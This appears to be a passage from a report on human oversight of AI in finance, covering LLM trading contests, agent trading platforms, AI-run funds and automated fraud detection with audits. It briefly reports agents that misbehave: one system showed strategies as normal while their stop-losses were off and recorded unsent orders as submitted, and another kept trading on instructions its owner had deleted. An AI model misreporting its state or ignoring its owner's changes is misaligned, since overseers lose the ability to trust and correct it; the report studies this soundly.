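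Paying people for good decisions did not prevent weak checking. Dell'Acqua offered recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, or at most 63 cents for each application that counted, on top of an average wage of about $40 an hour. Gaudeul and colleagues also paid for results. Neither experiment varied the size of the payment or tested the cheaper scheme that theory suggests, which is to pay people for each machine error they catch.

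A bank could also ask the analyst to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Yang and colleagues' customers did this, and the advice still changed their final decisions. But every customer followed the same procedure, so the experiment can't show whether recording a judgement first made them more critical. This step might add little time in fraud work. Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts took about 44 seconds per payment without the score and 38 with it, excluding the time added for senior colleagues. The bank would also gain two separate judgements of each payment, which it could combine statistically, as Cao and colleagues did with share forecasts.

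Evidence is mixed on whether practice and feedback help people check AI decisions. Dell'Acqua told recruiters whether they were right on the first twelve applications, and those using the 75% accurate AI learned to work better with it. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also report that child welfare experts in Britain did correct an algorithm's wrong advice.

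Planted test cases are easier to justify as a way to measure checking than to improve it, because none of these experiments compared checkers who expected planted errors with checkers who didn't. A bank that slipped 100 known frauds into an analyst's queue could estimate her miss rate to within about 10 percentage points, and most arguments about human oversight rest on less evidence than that. The bank would have to plant the frauds without making the model look unreliable, the danger Bainbridge warned about.

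Giving people fewer cases works only if the system picks the right ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other needed 39.2%, about a third more, probably because it was worse at identifying the cases it would get wrong. A bank that chose between them on accuracy alone could misjudge how many reviewers it needed.

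The online retailer's analysts reviewed only the uncertain payments, and they still missed about half the frauds among them. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that a senior analyst who contacted the customer would very probably reach the right answer. The researchers assumed this without testing it.

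## AI agents and AI-run funds trading in live markets

Live trading avoids the look-ahead bias that makes backtests of language models hard to trust, because a model can't be trained on future prices. But most live tests are short because they can't run faster than the market, and the people who publish results have often built the agent or sell tools for building one. That should make the published results look better than they are. Even so, most language-model agents that have traded by themselves in public have lost money.

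### Trading contests

In autumn 2025, a start-up called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena. Its staff wrote the instructions and the surrounding software, then left the trading to the models. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four models lost money, including ChatGPT, which lost 63% of its stake. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489. On 27 October both had doubled their money, so they would have looked like much better traders if the contest had ended that day.

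Nof1 blamed much of the early trouble on trading costs, because the models traded too often for small gains. Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 in fees, more than 40% of the profit it would have made without them. But fees don't explain the worst results. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees and lost $5,671, so it would have lost over $4,000 even without fees.

Eight models took part in the next round, which began on 19 November 2025 according to Struct, a prediction-market site. They traded US technology shares in four two-week contests, and each model started each contest with $10,000. The contests tested trading on various signals, defensive trading, reacting to rivals, and trading with a lot of borrowed money (high leverage). Business Standard reports that the models lost about a third of their combined $320,000 and made a profit in only six of the 32 results.

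Grok 4.20 achieved the best result, in the contest where each model had information on its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. The models also tended to take different kinds of risk. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini sometimes bet on falling ones, and Qwen borrowed heavily. A fund that switched models without changing its mandate might therefore end up with a very different portfolio.

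The 32 results provide less evidence than 32 independent results would, because in each contest all eight models traded the same kind of share over the same two weeks. A single winner is also weak evidence. The blog Flat Circle found that at least one model made money in each of 11 trading contests it tracked, but the median model did so in only two. If eight independent models each had a 19% chance of making a profit, the rate in this round of Alpha Arena, at least one would make a profit in about four contests out of five.

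Public contests may also understate what agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects that the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no trading bot with a lasting edge but points out that anyone who had one would keep it secret. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says a model needs sophisticated software and data around it to have a chance. In 2026 his firm was preparing a second season in which the models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading.

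### Thousands of agents with owners

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe DX Terminal Pro, a trading platform their own research group ran, in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, 3,505 agents traded on the platform. Unlike the models in Alpha Arena, they traded for owners, who had set them up and supplied the money. Each agent controlled a vault, an account that held its owner's ether (a cryptocurrency), and traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend on attention.

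The owner could adjust five sliders, such as risk and trading frequency, and write instructions in ordinary language. She could also withdraw uninvested money, pause the agent or order it to sell everything. But she couldn't choose individual trades. About every five minutes, the agent decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The owner was therefore a human on the loop, who could influence the strategy and stop the agent.

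*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median vault ended with about 49% of its starting value and that 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Owners as a group nevertheless withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so some vaults, presumably larger or more cautious ones, must have done far better than the median. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by almost 5% before an agent could sell it without a loss. The platform also eliminated the weakest coin from time to time. The study had no human comparison group, and human traders might have lost just as much in such a market.

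The agents often acted together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same coin within one hour. Wang and Saxena had assumed in their simulation that large numbers of agents would react alike, and these agents did so with real money. But they all ran on the same model and a common set of instructions, so agents at competing funds would probably be less alike.

The group's second platform ran from June 2026, with about 100 agents active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that let traders bet on an asset's price with borrowed money. Most accounts traded simulated money at live prices, and only six users traded with real money. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with private traders' accounts on the same exchange in mid-August.

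| | AI agents | Private traders' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time held | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |

The trade figures cover only four days, and the researchers took the private traders from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who had already lost everything. However, the simulation favoured the agents, because they paid none of the exchange's funding charges and always traded at the displayed price. Over the seven weeks to 26 July, the agents lost about $217,000 in total. They would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so their choice of trades was also poor.

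### What the settings decided

The agents acted as they did largely because of settings and screens that an owner might not think of as investment decisions.

Each agent saw a short list of coins and other assets: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most traded. Nearly half of the agents' new positions were in listed assets, against about 9% if they had picked at random. Agents opened 290 new positions in the third-biggest riser and 160 in the fourth-biggest, which was not on the list. Barton and colleagues estimate that being listed made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen. Assets on either side of the cut-off were otherwise alike, which makes this the strongest causal evidence in their study. The decision to list three risers instead of four therefore affected where the agents put their money.

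The agents' leverage depended mostly on a risk slider. Each step up raised it by about 0.4 times the agent's stake. Median leverage stayed at five times the stake in both calm and volatile markets, and at that level a 4% fall in price costs a fifth of the stake. The most volatile sixth of the positions moved 5.7 times as much per hour as the calmest sixth, but the agents did not borrow less for them. A human risk manager would normally have cut those positions.

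The exchange forcibly closed positions when losses had nearly used up the stake. These forced closures affected 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that chased recent price rises and were set to trade at the maximum frequency held 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures. Similar agents with a lower frequency setting had no forced closures.

Better instructions helped less than one might expect. In nearly half of cases, agents worked out in writing how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position, then chose the same size anyway. The exchange was more likely to force-close positions with this calculation (5.8%) than those without it (1.2%), perhaps because agents did it mainly when planning an aggressive trade. By contrast, automatic orders to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage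 points per position, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried made the agents profitable.

Small changes in the instructions could still have large effects. In tests before the first platform opened, moving one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. The effects of an owner's instructions could be just as unpredictable. On the first platform, the trading-frequency slider limited what the written instructions could achieve, while on the second, the written instructions often overrode the slider. One owner deleted her instructions to change the strategy, but her agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under the deleted instructions and was still citing them three weeks later.

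Barton and colleagues conclude that the software around the model matters more than the model. Their data don't fully support this, because the first platform used a single model and nearly all the active agents on the second used another. The group also replayed 416 recorded situations with three newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in decision quality, although the cheapest run cost $8.25 and the Claude run cost $203.61. This makes it unlikely that a fund could fix a badly designed trading system by buying a better model. However, this was an internal test of trades lasting hours, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for stronger models in slower work, such as reading accounts.

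The study also provides a rare measure of luck. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, and starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a profit into a loss. In the first season of Alpha Arena, first-place Qwen3 Max finished no more than $3,500 ahead of second-place DeepSeek.

Of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and other fixed controls, 41% made a profit, compared with 16% of all owners. They may have done better because they were more experienced. Even if the controls helped, these owners contributed by deciding a few things in advance and then leaving the agent alone.

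### An agent that rewrote its own rules

The owners of those vaults set the strategy themselves. Zhang (2026) describes *AllPath*, a personal trading agent that proposes changes to its own strategy. Its only operator, who is also the paper's first author, approved each change at first and later let them through automatically. AllPath trades US shares and options in a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money.

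Every night the agent reviews the day and may propose new rules for buying and selling. From 11 to 27 August 2026, no change took effect without the operator's approval. The agent made six proposals, and the operator accepted four and vetoed two. One accepted change fixed a limit on the size of a holding. The limit had never worked because it was written as a percentage, while the software measured holdings as fractions. Both vetoed proposals were to buy more shares in chip companies after their prices had risen. The operator thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for lower prices. These vetoes rested on the operator's view of the market, and a computer could not have detected any error in the proposals.

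For the next five weeks, the agent's changes took effect without approval, usually within two minutes, compared with a median of 8.8 hours before. Of its 56 changes, 32 applied to the paper account and 24 to a separate record of the operator's real holdings that could not place orders. The changes added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. Some removals may have been part of a wider change of strategy, so the 11 rules were not necessarily all mistakes. But on an account with real money, removing a bad rule after eight days would not have undone the trades made under it.

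Automation saved the operator less work than one might infer from the number 56. During the same five weeks, the operator ruled on 54 other strategy changes that came through chat with the agent and approved 53 of them. Some of these changes removed rules that the agent had added at night. The operator also found faults that every automatic check had missed. In one case, four strategies went unmonitored for days with their stop-losses switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. In another, the system recorded orders as submitted when they had never gone through.

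Zhang reports no returns, and seven and a half weeks would be too short to interpret them, so we don't know whether the two vetoes saved or cost money. AllPath is one person's project, but it shows how human review can move from before a decision to a week after it without becoming much lighter.

### Funds run by machines

A fund that trades less often than these agents gives its managers more time to check each decision, but they also wait longer to find out whether the decisions are good. Ai Funds (2026), a Californian investment adviser, launched HIAI, an exchange-traded fund that anyone with a brokerage account can buy, on 21 August 2026. A model called BAILA picks 40 to 60 stocks from the 1,000 most heavily traded in the United States, reviews them weekly and can move money into cash. It calculates probabilities by comparing current conditions with more than 30 years of market history,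 so it is more like the Stanford "AI analyst" than a language model with tools.

Tal Schwartz, the firm's chief executive, says in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* that the AI makes decisions itself rather than helping a portfolio manager make them. People still design the model, set its goal and choose which shares it may buy, but the portfolio manager's job has gone. According to Ai Funds (2026), BAILA also changes the job of financial advisers, who use its model portfolios, by leaving them more time for planning and talking to clients.

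HIAI aims to beat the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, over a full market cycle, which usually takes years. The fund has existed for only a few months. Its model, BAILA, has been in use since 2019, but that record is a weak guide to how the fund will perform because most of it comes from versions that could only recommend being fully invested or fully defensive. The version that Ai Funds released in February 2026 can also choose any level in between.

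At Poesis, a ten-person firm in California, AI agents choose 80 to 100 large US companies for the firm's first fund and decide when to buy and sell, according to The Insider, which cites Bloomberg. Co-founder Alex Popa and his team set the limits and approve the trades. Popa managed money at Capital Group for over 15 years. The other founder, Charles Elkan, ran machine learning at Goldman Sachs and wrote the 2001 paper on unequal error costs that the payment example in the theory section is based on.

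Approval is practical here because the fund expects to hold each share for about three years. With 90 holdings, it would make roughly 30 purchases and 30 sales a year, apart from changes in the size of existing holdings. That is little more than one decision a week, so a team could spend days on each. Anyone approving Qwen's trades in Alpha Arena would have had to review about 140 a day. The founders hope eventually to manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100 employees, and a low rate of trading would let them do that without giving up approval.

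In October the Poesis portfolio lost 0.3% while the S&P 500 lost almost 1%. The result covers only one month of investing the founders' own money, and the fund can hedge by betting against the index. An investor with 30% of her money in an index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about the same. The firm had also let agents run two strategies without approval for a week, and reported that both stayed within their mandates. A week is too short to show whether the agents can pick shares, though it is long enough to reveal a badly written limit.

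Poesis plans to charge outside clients 1% of assets a year and 20% of profits. If the performance fee applies to all profit left after the management fee, a client whose portfolio earns 10% keeps 7.2%. To match an index that returns 10%, the agents would have to earn 13.5% before fees. An agent can therefore beat the market and make its manager's results look better while its clients earn less than they would have in an index fund.

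Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, opened a fund with about $2 billion in 2024. Machine learning makes most of the fund's decisions, and people oversee data, risk and trading. Hedge funds rarely publish full results, so outsiders mostly learn about their returns from the firms and their investors, who have more reason to talk after a good year.

Survivorship bias can also inflate averages across many funds, such as the older finding that funds advertising their use of AI beat human-managed ones. Suppose 100 funds have no skill, and their annualized excess returns over five years average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across funds. If the worst 30 close and drop out of the database, the other 70 will seem to have beaten the index by about 2 points a year.

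Many managers have no plans to let a model make investment decisions. Don Cody, founder of Global Macro Asset Management, told The Daily Upside that AI "changes research hours spent, not investment judgment". Business Standard reports that large hedge funds use language models to read news and draft memos but still want a person involved when they trade real money.

### Private investors

Automated investing has a better record when it aims to spread risk than when it aims to beat the market. A robo-adviser asks clients about their goals and tolerance for risk, then uses a formula to recommend or manage a portfolio. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied one at an Indian brokerage. It calculated a better-balanced portfolio from each client's existing shares, and the client decided whether to accept the trades.

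Clients who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios fluctuated less and performed better. Those who had already held more than ten traded more after they adopted the tool, but their average performance did not improve. The tool also reduced common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and buying stocks because they had recently risen. People chose whether to use the tool, so some of the improvement may reflect a new interest in their investments. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the clients who gained had held too few stocks, which is an obvious and fixable problem.

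In 2026 several American brokerages went further and let customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade without asking. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times names Robinhood, Webull, Moomoo and Public among the platforms customers use. Moomoo's US chief executive estimates that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. One customer, Colin Edsman, has three Claude agents, which look for investments, check his positions before the market closes and write a weekly report. He says the agents are doing better than most of the accounts he runs himself.

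Another customer, Dean Ahrens, says his agent helped turn $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months by copying large options trades. One of his trades returned over 500%. If he had put $1,000 into it, that trade alone would account for the whole gain. A newspaper is also more likely to hear from customers whose agents made money than from those who lost money and stopped. The Wall Street Journal also cites research from the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which economists asked AI models to build investment strategies. The models favoured concentrated portfolios of expensive companies that were often in the news, which is nearly the opposite of what the Indian tool did to help people. Their strategies didn't appear to do better than passive benchmarks.

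These customers still write the agent's mandate, decide how much money to risk and choose when to stop. Robinhood keeps the money the agent trades in a separate account, which caps the loss from an ordinary mistake, provided the customer doesn't keep adding money. Robinhood also sends a notification for every trade, so the customer can supervise the agent.

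## Automated fraud detection in operation

A bank has to decide on every payment its customers send, so software decides nearly all of them. The head of fraud operations mainly chooses which ones go to an analyst. A fund, by contrast, can trade less often so that its managers have time to check each decision.

### Moving a threshold

The invented bank in the first section handled a million payments, of which 1,000 were frauds and 10,890 raised an alert. The head of fraud operations can move the score at which a payment raises an alert, which changes how many frauds the bank misses and how many honest payments it flags. The error rates below are invented, and each alert takes an analyst six minutes.

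| Alert threshold | Frauds missed | Honest payments marked | Alerts | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 (5%) | 29,970 (3%) | 30,920 | 3,092 |
| Original | 100 (10%) | 9,990 (1%) | 10,890 | 1,089 |
| High | 250 (25%) | 1,998 (0.2%) | 2,748 | 275 |
| Very high | 500 (50%) | 100 (0.01%) | 600 | 60 |

Moving from the original threshold to the low one flags 50 more frauds, but analysts have to find them among 20,030 extra alerts. Moving to the high threshold instead cuts the analysts' work by three-quarters but misses another 150 frauds. The bank needs a better model or more information to reduce both missed frauds and false alerts at once.

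If this bank automatically blocked every payment that scored above the very high threshold, it would stop 500 frauds but also 100 honest payments. It would save only 60 of the 1,089 hours, because most alerts have mid-range scores.

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a real system at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. The system looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. OCBC set the alert threshold at 0.8, which gave the best balance in its tests between finding mules and avoiding false alerts. A lower threshold would have produced more alerts than the analysts could handle.

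### Alerts that expire

Analysts who review suspicious instant payments have to work to a deadline. On Pix, Brazil's national instant-payment system, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 minutes at night. In one case described by Brazil's central bank, criminals took R$863,000 from five victims and moved it through four rounds of accounts in under five hours. In 2025 the central bank's recovery procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims.

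In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this system, in which a held transfer goes through if no analyst reaches it in time. They compared a rule with fixed thresholds for alerts and automatic blocks to one that raised the alert threshold as the queue grew and left every block to an analyst.

| | Fixed thresholds | Threshold rises with the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts: victims' money lost | 12% | 22% |
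| Six analysts: alerts that expired | 2% | 1% |
| Three analysts: victims' money lost | 32% | 31% |
| Three analysts: alerts that expired | 77% | 12% |

Without any intervention, victims lost 79%. The fixed rule was clearly better with a full team because its automatic blocks took no analyst time. With half the team, it kept sending alerts that nobody could review, and its advantage disappeared. When six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day rather than matched to the flow of alerts, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired.

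Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how well and how fast analysts work. Their simulated analysts take a median of six minutes per alert and wrongly refuse 3% of honest transfers. They stop 85% of transfers from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those in which a criminal has tricked the customer into paying. The scoring model may also be better than those real banks use, and the simulator did not reproduce the actual recovery rate for February to April 2026. The losses in the table are therefore not forecasts. The result for expired alerts is more credible, because alerts that keep six analysts busy 80% of the time are far too many for three. A bank that cuts its fraud team will probably need to change its thresholds as well.

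### What a language-model investigator adds

An investigating agent can do much of a first-level analyst's work. Starting from an alert, it gathers evidence, traces money to other accounts, drafts the case file and recommends closing or escalating the case.

Connections between accounts can reveal fraud that the details of a single payment do not. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, added 40 invented fraud rings to a synthetic set of payments. A scoring model that used only the details of each payment caught 30 of the 39 ring payments in the test. It caught all 39 when it also had information about the accounts' connections. However, the training data included other payments from the same rings, which made the task easier. The improvement came from giving an ordinary scoring model more data, so a bank may not need an agent to get it.

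A language model needs good evidence. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a test on money-laundering alerts, a language model working from the limited details in the alert did worse than conventional machine learning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of suspicious cases found with the share of alerts that are right, was 0.41 out of 1. A full system that retrieved evidence and checked its conclusions scored 0.62. Fixed rules scored 0.29 because they found 78% of the suspicious cases but only 18% of their alerts were right.

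More evidence did not help the agent in Sharma's main test. The agent, which ran on the 2024 model Llama 3.3, investigated 60 payments with inconclusive scores from the scoring model, half of which were fraudulent. It had access to the score and the reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It classified 39 payments correctly, while a rule that treated every score of at least 0.5 as fraud classified 43 correctly.

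The two disagreed on eight payments. The agent cleared all eight, but six were frauds. One was a withdrawal of about 412,000 through an account that had received money from nine senders. In its report, the agent mentioned the nine senders and described the score as the strongest evidence, but it still cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate past case was more similar than the nearest fraudulent one.

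A split of six to two could easily be chance. The sample may also make the agent look worse than it would be in practice, because half the sampled payments were frauds, compared with only about 0.18% of the uncertain payments in the full test data. The agent cleared two of the 30 honest payments that the score would have stopped, and six of the 30 frauds. At those rates, for every 100,000 uncertain payments, the agent would miss 36 more frauds and wrongly stop about 6,700 fewer honest payments. If a missed fraud cost £1,000 and a wrongful block £50, the agent would save far more than it lost. Two honest payments are far too few to support that conclusion, but accuracy in a sample that is half fraud is a poor basis for choosing between the agent and the score.

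Sharma also tested when to pass cases to a person. The agent could escalate cases itself but never did in 60 investigations. A rule that escalated cases where the agent contradicted a fairly confident score from the scoring model caught two, both agent errors. Sharma designed the rule after seeing these results, yet it still missed 19 errors among the other 58 cases. The scoring model had made the same mistake in 15 of those 19, so no rule based on disagreement between the two could have caught them.

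### Finding hijacked business accounts

The most detailed operating figures for an AI agent that investigates fraud come from Meta, where criminals take over business accounts to buy fraudulent advertisements. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works through an expert's checklist. For example, it checks whether the advertised website is new to the business and whether the person who made the advertisement usually makes ones like it.

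The agent took an average of 175 seconds per review across 330 reviews. That is faster than the five to ten minutes Sanction Scanner gives for an analyst's first look at a money-laundering alert, though the tasks differ. It would be fast enough for a payment that a bank can hold for half an hour, but too slow for one that must go through in seconds.

The researchers tested the agent on 397 difficult accounts, treating experts' decisions as the correct answers. They also tested a combined system in which the agent collected the evidence and the verdict came from a separate set of rules and probabilities learned from the experts' decisions. The counts below follow from the published error figures.

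| | Hijacked accounts found | Hijacked accounts missed | Other accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46 | 4 | 138 | 25% |
| Agent with separate verdict | 33 | 17 | 41 | 45% |
| Human reviewers | 26 | 24 | 25 | 51% |

The best choice depends on how much each type of error costs. The separate verdict avoided 97 of the agent's false alarms but missed 13 more hijacked accounts, so it is better unless missing a hijacked account costs more than about 7.5 times as much as a false alarm. The combined system is better than the human reviewers if a miss costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm.

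These ratios are rough. The counts imply 50 hijacked accounts, but Palma and colleagues elsewhere report 60 out of the same total. Overall performance did not differ statistically significantly between the combined system and the human reviewers, who were trained contractors, not the experts who supplied the answers. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. The researchers did not test whether better instructions would have improved its verdicts.

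One case shows what the combined system could add. A human reviewer cleared an account because an established business was paying for the advertisements and the website was more than a year old. The expert agreed with the system, which flagged the account because it had no advertising history and had suddenly changed both language and target country.

The deployed system makes routine decisions by itself, and people review only the managed accounts where a mistake would do the most damage. This is good evidence that software can take over some work from contract reviewers without doing noticeably worse. But more than half of the system's flags in the difficult sample were wrong, and it still depends on experts for the decisions it learns from.

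### Results from a bank

Banks publish little about how automated fraud detection systems perform. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None clearly reported the time or cost per decision, or whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. The sources contained little about fraud detection at banks, and Gabani worked alone and did not search specifically for fraud studies that reported time or cost.

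OCBC is an exception. In its first month of use, the bank's mule detection system raised 302 alerts, compared with 211 under the old rules. Analysts confirmed 89% of them as mules, up from 61%. That implies about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from 129, and 33 false alerts, down from 82. Zhang and colleagues claim a smaller gain, of 60% beyond what existing reviews found, presumably because other staff would have caught some of these accounts anyway.

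This is a large improvement in analysts' productivity, but the result comes from one month and from the bank's own staff. The analysts who confirmed the alerts could also see the model's explanation, which may have influenced them. Three full-time analysts still handled the alerts, which had increased in number, so the improvement does not show that the bank could manage with fewer people.

A conventional scoring model selected the cases, and a language model only wrote a short summary of the main reasons for each score. In a trial of three language models on 20 confirmed cases, the one OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. All three sometimes overstated a factor's contribution, occasionally tenfold. Analysts said the summaries made the first look at a case easier, but the bank did not report how much time they saved or whether they improved decisions. Explanations had not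 improved decisions by the online retailer's analysts.

Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for fighting financial crime, estimates that false alerts take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours, according to Sharma. If the vendor's figure is right, even a perfect filter for false alerts would free only about a quarter of a team's time. To save more, teams would have to investigate real cases faster.

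### Errors that never reach the records

If a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the victim may report it, but if the bank blocks an honest payment, nothing happens to prove it was honest. The bank's own decisions therefore determine which outcomes it sees. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the invented bank automatically blocks the 600 payments above its very high threshold, 100 of which are honest. Thirty of those customers complain and prove their case, while the other 70 pay some other way. The bank's records show 570 frauds in 600 blocks, an accuracy of 95%, but the true figure is 83%. If the bank trains its next model on these records, 70 honest payments will be labeled as fraud, and the model may block more like them.

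OCBC's test results have a similar weakness. A threshold of 0.8 caught 82% of mules, but only among cases that analysts had reviewed. Suppose that, in a week with 25,000 cases, analysts investigate 100 and confirm 89 as mules. If one in 200 of the remaining cases is also a mule, the bank has missed about 125 and found only 42% of the total. The real number of missed mules is unknown because analysts did not investigate the remaining cases.

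An agent that closes alerts by itself would make this worse. An analyst's review is often the only source of information about a doubtful case, so automating it removes the evidence needed to check whether the automation works.

### Checking a random sample

A bank can recover some of this evidence by checking a random sample of the decisions its software makes alone. An analyst could investigate the sampled approvals without waiting for a complaint. For blocked payments, the analyst could phone the customer, or the bank could release a few payments and accept the risk. The sample must be random because complaints and suspicious-looking cases are not representative.

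Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, turns this into a rule for deciding how much to automate. The bank first sets the highest error rate it will accept. Software may decide payments in a given score range only if recent audits show, with enough confidence, that its error rate in that range is below the limit. All other payments go to analysts.

In one worked example, Deng applies the rule to a day of online payments from a public dataset. The rule must keep fraud to at most 2% of automatically approved payments.

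1. Earlier audits covered 6,643 low-scoring payments and found 85 frauds, or 1.28%.
2. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1.91%, which is still below the limit.
3. The software therefore approves 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments.
4. There is not enough evidence to allow automatic blocks, so analysts decide the other 490.
5. Analysts also audit 308 of the approved payments, which brings their total to 798 reviews.

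The software decided on 85% of the payments, but the analysts' work fell by only 76% compared with reviewing every payment. The full records later showed that 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent, which was within the limit.

Auditing more payments can reduce the total number that analysts review. When Deng audited 5% of payments in this dataset, analysts had to review 27% in total, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%.

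The limit matters more than the audit rate. A limit of 2% is very loose for a bank where 0.1% of payments are fraudulent. When Deng tightened it to 0.1%, the software could not decide on its own about any of the payments in this dataset. Strict limits need a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the fraud rate is below 2%, a bank needs 149 random audits that find no fraud, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. Deng's method requires more because it tests many thresholds at once. Audits are also a slow way to learn what missed frauds look like. At the original threshold, the invented bank approves one fraud for about every 9,900 payments, so analysts would have to audit roughly that many to find one.

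Deng simulated the audits and assumed that each revealed the truth, but the retailer's analysts missed about half of the frauds they reviewed. If the auditors in the example had also missed half, there would have been about 170 frauds, not 85, making up 2.6% of the audited payments, and the software would have exceeded the limit without anyone noticing. Audits therefore need the bank's best investigators and probably a call to the customer. The limit also applies to the number of payments rather than the amount of money. In a set of European card payments, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments.

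### Late answers and new tricks

Even a careful audit covers only past cases, and evidence of fraud can arrive late. Some scam victims complain within minutes, but others take days to realise what has happened, and Pix customers have 80 days to contest a transfer. In one of Deng's tests, on cryptocurrency transactions, the software could decide 75% of cases alone when audit results were available immediately, but only 42% when they arrived seven time periods later.

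Criminals change their methods. If they find a way on Monday to make stolen payments score low, the first complaints may not arrive until Thursday. Until then, low-scoring payments will look as safe as ever in the bank's data. Deng proves that a bank cannot guarantee its present error rate from past outcomes and current scores unless it also assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change.

Deng therefore adds an allowance to the audited error rate for each day the evidence ages. In the online payments data, an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day reduced the share of payments that software could decide alone from 84% to 5%. The allowance has to be set by judgement because the available history was too sparse to estimate it. A bank that automates most of its decisions is in effect assuming that fraud will not change much before its next evidence arrives.

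Meta's system is designed to shorten this delay. Palma and colleagues monitor how often each rule is right and can fit the rules to new expert decisions within minutes, but the experts have to recognise the new trick first. The researchers have not yet measured how quickly the rules go out of date.

PixSim also simulates fraud that changes over time, and wrongful blocks per day rose by 5% to 14% under that condition. But the simulated criminals change on a schedule, not in response to what the bank blocks, so real adaptation could have a quite different effect.

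### Customers blocked by mistake

Human reviewers can also block honest customers' transfers. In the PixSim run with six analysts, the fixed rule refused 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days. Analysts were responsible for 361 of them, because the simulation assumes that they wrongly refuse 3% of the honest transfers they see. Automatic blocking can do far more damage if the model is poor. With the weakest scoring model in the simulation, the same rule refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers. The combined cost of fraud and wrongful blocks was 7.8 times the victims' money at stake, so the bank would have done better to approve everything.

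In that calculation, a wrongful block costs R$50 plus 2% of the payment, a figure for which Zeimarani and colleagues had no public source. An average also leaves out large differences between customers. A customer may lose a flat because a block delayed the deposit, which is far more serious than having to pay a restaurant bill with another card.

The consequences are worse when a bank labels the customer as suspicious, not just the payment. In Brazil, a bank that marks a customer for fraud must refuse all of that customer's Pix payments, in or out, except refunds. The mark lasts five years. Since September 2026, customers have had the right to contest it and receive a decision within seven days. A later section covers Bank of America's freezing of benefit accounts and Michigan's false fraud findings, which show how much harm mistaken labels can do.

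Some groups are also wrongly flagged more often than others. Of the Meta agent's 138 false alarms, 109 involved a legitimate change in a business's advertising, such as a new language or target country. A business is therefore most likely to trigger a false alarm when it expands. OCBC's model excludes gender and ethnicity but uses age, which influenced its scores more than any other factor, and it flagged older customers disproportionately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. Even if that is true, an honest older customer is more likely to be investigated than a younger one with the same transactions.

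An easy way to appeal would help customers who were wrongly blocked and give the bank some of the outcomes missing from its records. But the customers who appeal are not a random sample of those wrongly blocked, so the bank would still need audits to find out how many never complained.

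## Surveys and job data on autonomy and managers' work

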